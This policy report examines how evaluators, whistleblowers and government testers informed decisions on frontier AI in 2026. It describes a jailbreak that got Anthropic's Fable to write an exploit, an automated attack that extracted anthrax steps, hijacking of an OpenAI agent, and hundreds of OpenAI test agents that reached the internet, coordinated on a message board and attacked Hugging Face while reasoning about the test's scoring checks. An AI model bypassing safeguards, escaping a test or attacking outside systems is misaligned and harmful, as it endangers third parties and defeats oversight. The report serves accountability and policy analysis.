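Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two of them, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says that evaluators need expertise and independence, including no equity in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic, says repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators can't repeat an assessment based on internal records they can't see.

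*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to step aside.

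The point about authority seems right, because both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily and no American law obliges them to continue. An evaluator who expects to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful. METR depends on the company it is studying for each piece of evidence. During the November study, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and time with researchers. This was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

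The concern about reviewers' closeness to the company is harder to assess. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's main safety document "far from adequate", but friendship could still affect the many small judgments that are left out of summaries. Using several assessors, as OpenAI is doing, helps if they review enough of the same material to be able to disagree.

Giving outside assessors access also creates security risks. METR disclosed that earlier this year attackers stole a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers, so companies have a reasonable argument for limiting what each assessor can take away.

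Companies also choose whether to let outside evaluators in at all. The four that joined METR's pilot probably had less to fear from inspection than some that didn't, so the findings may make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

Governments mostly receive the same published report as everyone else. They can also call evaluators as witnesses, as the US Senate did when METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony on AI agent incidents in September. But an evaluator presumably can't tell senators in public what a company has redacted from a report. Testing by government bodies avoids that problem but has others.

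### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Employees may see things that a company does not agree to show embedded assessors. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, tried to learn what makes whistleblowers come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

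At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases, often alongside others. At least ten people also held a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Because whistleblowers like to look principled, the researchers compared several accounts of each case and recorded a motive only when the evidence was good.

Many suffered consequences for what they did. The figures below are ranges because some information is missing. Unclear cases are counted as lacking the feature in the lower figure and as having it in the higher one.

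| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. Most spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That would be prompt in a bank or a power company, but in a year a frontier lab could already have used the model in question to help build its replacements.

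These whistleblowers aren't typical, because all of them got their information out and were well known enough to appear on a list. The sample would not include an engineer who complained, lost her job and gave up, or one who decided that complaining wasn't worth the trouble. Retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower than the table shows. Only four people sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to how rarely anonymous sources become famous. The finding about moral motives is more reliable, since a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found much the same.

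### Designing an office for AI

Several American laws already protect some AI whistleblowers after they report. Beri and Baker also want a central office that receives and investigates tips about AI companies and protects the people who send them.

The first recommendation is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays them 10–30% of any penalty that results from their tip. Only four of the 30 people in the study used a legal process that could have rewarded them, so the fact that money played a modest role in these cases doesn't show that rewards fail. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI, because staff at top developers would be risking very large incomes. But the reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could break the law together and share the profit.

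When a whistleblower's reward is a percentage of the fine, its size depends on how large the fine is. At the SEC's rates, California's maximum fine of $1m per violation would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher at a frontier developer earns in a year. At the same rates, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20bn in revenue would yield $60m to $180m. California would have to raise its fines before a reward scheme there could persuade many people to report violations.

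The office would also need enough staff. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which is about 500 to 830 tips each. Fear that nobody would act on a report was a deterrent in at least 40% of the 30 cases, about as common as fear of retaliation, so a slow office would discourage the people it most needs to hear from.

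Anonymity is harder to offer in AI than in most industries. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, with strong security. But if only twenty researchers have used an internal model, a detailed report about it narrows the source to those twenty. The office receiving the report could partly address this by asking the company for a broad set of records, so that the request doesn't reveal what the tip was about.

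Their last recommendation, a service that advises people before they report, may matter most for frontier AI. In at least 90% of the cases, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But an employee at an AI company may know that a model did something alarming without knowing whether it broke any rule, and often it will not have broken one. Under California's definition of a critical incident, for example, a break-in that injured nobody would probably not count. A whistleblower office can enforce a law only if the law is clear enough for employees to recognise violations.

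### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

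The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts could both be true, because a researcher could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would have to see the policy, the messages and whatever OpenAI had agreed METR could learn.

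The dismissals could make other employees wary of talking to evaluators, regardless of who was right. Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from researchers who explained what the internal numbers meant. If staff believe that a careless answer to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say only what a manager has approved, and the evaluator will learn little more than she could from a report. OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors a month after the dismissals. OpenAI's agreements with assessors could reduce this fear by setting out in advance what employees may tell them and by barring punishment for honest mistakes about what they may share.

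## Government decisions made with incomplete information in 2026

Officials made several decisions about frontier models in 2026 without most of the information that evaluators or developers' employees could have given them. Three episodes can be reconstructed from public sources: Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model in April, the limits that the US government put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and the break-ins by AI agents that companies began disclosing in July. Much of the detail comes from anonymous sources who have a stake in the events and whose accounts sometimes conflict.

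### The Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved in the dispute that followed, reports that the first twelve partners were all American technology or financial firms. Anthropic then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

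Anthropic coordinated with those agencies over the release, so some officials presumably knew about Mythos before the public did. But Herrera and Nolan don't date the first briefing, and neither does *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's 30 June account of its dealings with the government. The post describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and others on the approach behind Executive Order 14409, which puts the start of that work at about 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. It also mentions nearly two years of earlier cooperation on testing, so officials already had some knowledge to draw on.

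Part of the warning was easy to check, because when a model finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can reproduce the flaw without trusting the model's developer. Anthropic published summaries of Mythos's benchmark scores but, as Ding notes, reported unpatched flaws first to those who could fix them, a practice called coordinated disclosure. That was the responsible choice, but it kept the best evidence from the public until the flaws were fixed.

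It was harder to check whether Mythos was so far ahead of other models that releasing it would be reckless, because officials would have had to run Mythos and its rivals on the same software. The National Security Agency was using the latest Mythos by June, but access elsewhere in government was uneven, and the rollout sometimes went badly for a key cybersecurity agency, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

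The government had probably made this harder for itself. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't accept Pentagon contract terms allowing "any lawful purpose" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban on government use, and the government appealed.

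OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic, so officials had as much reason to discount his opinion as Anthropic's. Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cyber tools, which it had run since February.

In the economic model of cheap talk, an official learns more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance, because she knows that the developer wants lax rules. This no longer holds if the warning also advertises the product. Anthropic was raising money that spring at a valuation of $965bn, and a reputation for having the most powerful model probably helped. The warning could still have been accurate, but officials could not have worked out what Mythos could do from Anthropic's motives.

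The government put no limits on Mythos in April. It discussed with Anthropic who should have access, and it worked on the executive order, which Trump signed eight weeks after the announcement. Lawfare reports that Trump postponed the order in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called to pass on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Missing facts explain little of the delay, since even a complete briefing on Mythos wouldn't have settled whether those fears were justified.

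Better information sharing might have prevented a quarrel over Glasswing's membership. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. In this case the government had information that Anthropic lacked, and if Anthropic had shown officials the extra names first, they could have raised their concern before anyone got access. Instead, security officials lost trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before the company's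 next release.

### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic next released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to Glasswing partners. The timeline below combines Herrera and Nolan's account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Times are Eastern.

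| When | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before release | US and UK government testers helped to probe Fable's safeguards | Anthropic had told the government the release date several times, and officials hadn't objected, by the company's account |
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Amazon's researchers, testing Fable that week, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic |
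| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a White House call about something else, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Senior officials now knew of the bypass; at least five other companies also contacted them |
| 12 June, 1pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic's side says they gave no details of the threat |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model | The letter didn't specify the concern |
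| 12 June, about 10pm | Anthropic switched both models off for everyone | The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign |

US export law treats giving technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or pull Fable (Fortune, 2026), and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026). A source familiar with Anthropic said that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable as a threat. If that is right, the company had an hour and a half to answer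 a charge that nobody had explained. It is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

### What the bypass proved

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, this one essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

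Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic lists, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that people defending a system would ask.

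The government also had what it needed to make this comparison, since it had Amazon's report and the other models were public. A competent tester could probably have done it in an afternoon.

But the comparison answers only part of the officials' concern. A jailbreak that produces only harmless results has still bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic itself had called the model behind Fable's safeguards better at hacking than any other, and officials might reasonably have worried about what the next user would get out of it. Anthropic replies that it had set its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block many harmless tasks as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unlocked only tasks within that margin. To check that, a tester would have to try the technique on attacks that only Mythos can carry out. The result should have decided the matter, but the test would have taken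 longer than ninety minutes.

A short suspension might have been a sensible way to allow time for that test, but the government didn't present the order that way. Anthropic received no criteria for having the suspension lifted. The suspension also hurt defenders, including the NSA, which lost its own access to Mythos. On the public evidence, the government overreacted, although officials may have had classified reasons.

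Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July, saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call." When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, as CAISSI was then called (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These accounts could both be true, since a very dangerous model can have strong safeguards. Without the assessment, outsiders can't tell what it concluded or whether CAISI had finished it before the letter went out.

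### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks, according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after they were imposed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks".

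In that time Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. These commitments should narrow the access gap, but government testers will also rely on the company they are testing for some of their computing power and staff support.

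Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also writing the first draft of a common scale for jailbreaks, to give companies and governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because Haiku could match the result, but high on the last, because anyone might think of asking a model to fix some code. Whether a case like this one counts as an emergency would depend largely on how the scale weighs those two measures.

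### The request to OpenAI

The government intervened with OpenAI before its intervention with Anthropic had ended. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June, OpenAI said that customers would need government clearance before getting access, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

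Officials knew more this time. OpenAI had been working with them on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown, and the White House had already previewed what the model could do. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, which suggests that the government had learned from the previous two weeks. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model publicly on 9 July.

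A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI may still have felt pressured, even if that is legally true. A competitor had just lost its best product in nine hours, and Altman told his staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

### "Presidential regulation"

Both restrictions ended in private negotiation, and neither produced a rule that other developers could consult. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe them as "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. In its purest form, a president imposes economic rules directly, bypassing both Congress and the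 agencies. The June cases fit this description loosely, because a department wrote to Anthropic and White House offices approached OpenAI, but the government still skipped most of the same procedures.

Kessler confirmed that the Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve these letters, and no interagency review took place. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all.

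Other lawyers doubted the letter's legal basis. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems, and that it might conflict with court decisions treating published code as protected speech. Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* had already criticised the executive order on similar grounds, for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

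These objections are about power, but they also matter for information. Ordinary rulemaking requires an agency to publish its reasons and read the replies, and somebody would surely have replied that Haiku could write the same exploit. A government that believed attackers were about to copy Amazon's technique couldn't have waited months for comments, but it could have spent a day asking its own testers.

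The industry disliked the alternative to regulation. By late June, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

### Break-ins that came to light late

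The July case began in an internal OpenAI hacking test. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), a mathematical study of the published record, reports that between about 9 and 12 July, AI agents in the test reached the open internet, about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, and 684 attacked Hugging Face's systems. The table also covers the four break-ins that Anthropic later found in its own records.

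| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | About 9–12 July | By 21 July | First statement on 21 July, full account on 26 August |
| Anthropic's first three | The earliest in April | After OpenAI's disclosure | Later in the summer |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 10 September, when CBS News linked to a report on it |

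OpenAI released its first statement about nine days after the agents' main coordinators had stopped, which isn't slow for a company investigating an incident this strange. The full account followed 36 days later. Graber relies on the August accounts for the message board, so an official who had read only the July statement might have pictured one model leaving its test instead of hundreds working together. The White House finalised its testing framework on 3 August, after the first statement but before the full account.

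It isn't clear when OpenAI told any government about the attack. American law probably didn't require it to, given how narrowly California defines a critical incident. If OpenAI discovered the attack on 12 July and a rule had covered it, a 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell officials by 15 July, six days before the public found out. California's usual 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 July, after the public knew.

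No reporting deadline would have helped with the break-ins by Anthropic's models, because a deadline only starts to run when the company finds an incident. The January incident went unnoticed in the company's records for about seven months. For 18 days in June, Anthropic's experts and government officials argued over whether Fable might help somebody break into a computer. Anthropic's models had already carried out at least two break-ins by then, but neither side knew to ask about them because nobody had read the logs that recorded them.

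Earlier notice of the Hugging Face attack might therefore have helped most by prompting other companies to search their records sooner. This complicates Ding's case for confidential reporting, because if OpenAI had told only a government office, Anthropic might not have searched its records. The office would have had to pass on enough detail for other developers to know what to search for.

Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened. The agents had read the published paper behind the test and correctly concluded that the scoring system it described would check how they had solved each task. OpenAI's internal version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Someone relying on the paper alone would have got this wrong. Graber also wants to test whether agents that took orders from a coordinator were more likely to attack, but the public data don't show which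 agents received orders.

The main federal steps that followed were the unpublished framework and the September pact, both voluntary.

### Inaction, overreaction and dependence

In June, the government took one day to shut down a product over a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. In July, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company, and the government issued no comparable public order. If officials had responded only to the severity of each incident, they would have issued an order in July and not in June.

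One reason is that the government could use export controls to address June's problem. These restrict who can use a model, and Fable was on sale to the public. In July, the attack was over before the public heard of it, and the agents came from a test that no customer could access. Timing and source probably mattered too. Jassy took a fresh and alarming finding straight to a cabinet secretary, whereas the Hugging Face story came out in stages.

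Officials depended on companies in all three episodes. In April they relied on Anthropic to describe Mythos. In June they learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They then needed Anthropic's engineers to fix it and OpenAI's engineers to help them through the next review. In July they were waiting for companies to search their own logs. The missing information did not consistently lead the government to do too much or too little.

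Some of the missing information was already inside the government, so more disclosure by developers wouldn't have fixed that part of the problem. US testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before its release, but the decision went ahead without an interagency review. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies in July.

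### How much was politics

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the June order arrived. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

OpenAI had a similarly capable model and much better relations with the White House, and it received a request instead of an ultimatum. But its model was still unreleased, nobody had reported a jailbreak, officials had seen more of the model in advance, and the company agreed to what they asked. Any of these differences could also explain the gentler treatment. The administration was also not clearly divided into supporters and opponents of Anthropic. Sacks defended the order on 14 June, but by the end of the month he was warning that restricting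 access to America's best models risked undercutting Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Politics probably affected the tone and speed of the June order more than it affected the underlying worry, which the NSA had held for weeks and which officials then applied to OpenAI too. This is a judgment based on newspaper reports, and three episodes can't support a much firmer conclusion. They all involve one country, one administration and the same two developers. All three also became news, so they leave out any case in which a well-informed official quietly made a good decision or a company hid a danger that nobody discovered. Nor can anyone know what Bessent's staff would have done if they had run Amazon's prompts through Haiku before calling Anthropic. They might have let Fable stay available, or they might have distrusted the company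 and acted anyway.

Some of this can be found in government files. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, and when anyone first told Anthropic about the concern. Dated answers to those three questions would show whether officials lacked the facts on 12 June or had them and went ahead.

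## The record of technical expertise inside government

Hiring technical experts is the obvious way for a government to narrow the expertise gap, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will use them. When American officials restricted Fable in June, the government already employed people who had tested its safeguards, though it isn't clear how much their findings influenced the decision. Three public bodies have tried this approach for frontier AI: CAISI in the United States, AISI in Britain and the EU AI Office in Brussels. The US Congress tried something similar in 1972.

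### Three offices compared

CAISI gets $10m a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November. That puts AISI's budget at around $80m a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360m (about $480m) in British government backing, enough for six years at that rate. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, so it spends about $800,000 per employee, presumably much of it on computing and outside research.

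If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $10m would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare. The European Commission has put the office's staff at more than 125, but many are lawyers, economists and policy officials, and the office also promotes the use of AI in European industry. It can also draw on outside expertise. In 2025 it offered about €9m in contracts for technical help with AI safety, and the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

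| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10m | About $80m | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Enough money for about 40 | Roughly 100 | More than 125, many of them not technical |
| Pay | Federal scales, which mostly stop just below $200,000 | Exempt from the usual limits; up to £145,000 (about $195,000) below senior leaders | Standard EU scales |
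| Power to demand information | None | None | Can demand documents and model access, and fine companies |
| Access to models | Agreements with five American developers | Goodwill of the leading developers | Can require it, since August 2026 |
| What it publishes | Tests of Chinese models; guidance on methods | Tests of leading models, research and software tools, though it keeps some results private | Mainly guidance and the Code of Practice |

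AISI has the most experience of testing frontier models but cannot require companies to provide them. The EU AI Office has that power, but there is little record yet by which to judge it.

### The pay gap

The British government exempted AISI from the usual civil service pay limits, Transformer reports. AISI's job adverts show the exemption as an allowance on top of an ordinary salary, and have offered technical staff a total of between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top, about £69,000 is ordinary salary and £76,000 is the allowance.

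Anthropic's 2025 adverts for research scientists on its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, offered $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. AISI's salary range converts to about $87,000 to $195,000, so its best-paid specialists earn much less than the lowest salary Anthropic advertised. Paying 100 people $560,000 instead of $195,000 would cost AISI another $36.5m a year, nearly half its budget.

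Even that would not include shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900bn by May 2026. Ignoring dilution, $10,000 of shares at the earlier valuation would be worth more than $2m at the later one.

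The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, some of them for what they called a "tour of duty". The allowance doesn't bring salaries up to what the companies pay, but it probably makes a few years in government affordable for someone renting in London.

Pay also can't explain why AISI has done better than CAISI over the past year, because ordinary US federal pay scales reach about the same maximum. AISI has a larger budget and can offer staff the chance to work on models that few people outside the companies have seen. CAISI can offer that work too, but it has had trouble keeping even a director.

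### What government testers found

In April, American officials were troubled by the question of how far Anthropic's Mythos was ahead of other models at hacking. AISI measured this with its best-known test, in which models attack a simulated company network that it had already built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from finding out what is on it to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a skilled human would need about 20 hours.

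In AISI's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Within weeks, AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

The difference between three successes and two is not statistically significant with so few attempts, so an official reading both results could conclude that Mythos was a real advance and that a competitor had roughly caught up within a month. No single company could have published that comparison, because OpenAI couldn't test Mythos freely and Anthropic had no early access to GPT-5.5. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The results are evidence that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended network, but much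 weaker evidence that it could take over a bank's.

The findings reached ministers quickly. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, warned British business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that once needed rare expertise. According to the law firm Wiggin, the letter cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that it also gave AISI's estimate that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, a rate equivalent to eightfold growth in a year.

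This is probably the clearest case of government expertise making a developer's claim useful to officials. Ministers didn't have to decide whether Anthropic was exaggerating to sell its product, because their own staff had tested it. Their response was modest, though. The letter told firms to follow existing official guidance and use existing security services, which was sensible advice before Mythos too.

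AISI also attacks the safeguards companies put on their models, and it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. In May, a *New York Times* reporter watched four of its experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until the chatbot gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. AISI reports such failures to the companies, which try to fix them. Officials can seldom tell from a system card's description of a safeguard how many hours of expert effort it would withstand.

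American government testers have shown that a developer underestimated flaws in its own product. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, an attacker could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

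Finding the danger required both access to the product and skill at breaking it. OpenAI didn't know about the danger, so a disclosure law wouldn't have revealed it.

Government testers can also track a whole market. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models now trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A legislator could use that figure to estimate how soon a worrying capability in closed models will appear in a model anyone can download. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. NIST also reports that these safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

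Despite these successes, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, so they can measure what a model does but often can't tell why. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore see only some of the results, which are unlikely to include a test that missed something important.

### The American testing agreements

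On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

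The agreements cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the terms, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because a model's normal safeguards hide what it can do, and someone who steals the weights can remove those safeguards.

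Developers "may" provide such a version, but they can also decline, and CAISI has no power to insist. The agreements narrow the access gap only as long as the five companies find it useful to keep them.

### CAISSI's year

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lost two directors in 2026. The administration fired the first within days of his hiring in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in charge by the time of the May agreements but resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has since also served as its acting director.

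The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 30 June. He argued in a letter that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public tests had warned American businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

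The centre still publishes some research, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's list includes the 17 July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and a later one of its successor, GLM-5.3. It also includes a joint exercise with AISI and draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what its user can do. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The main loss appears to be reports on leading American models, so American legislators may not see their government's findings about the companies they are considering regulating.

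Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how well a model hacks could help attackers choose a tool. The June executive order made the government's main cyber benchmark classified. But this risk doesn't justify withholding everything, since AISI published how many steps of an attack Mythos completed without publishing instructions for it.

The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes an October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House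 official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

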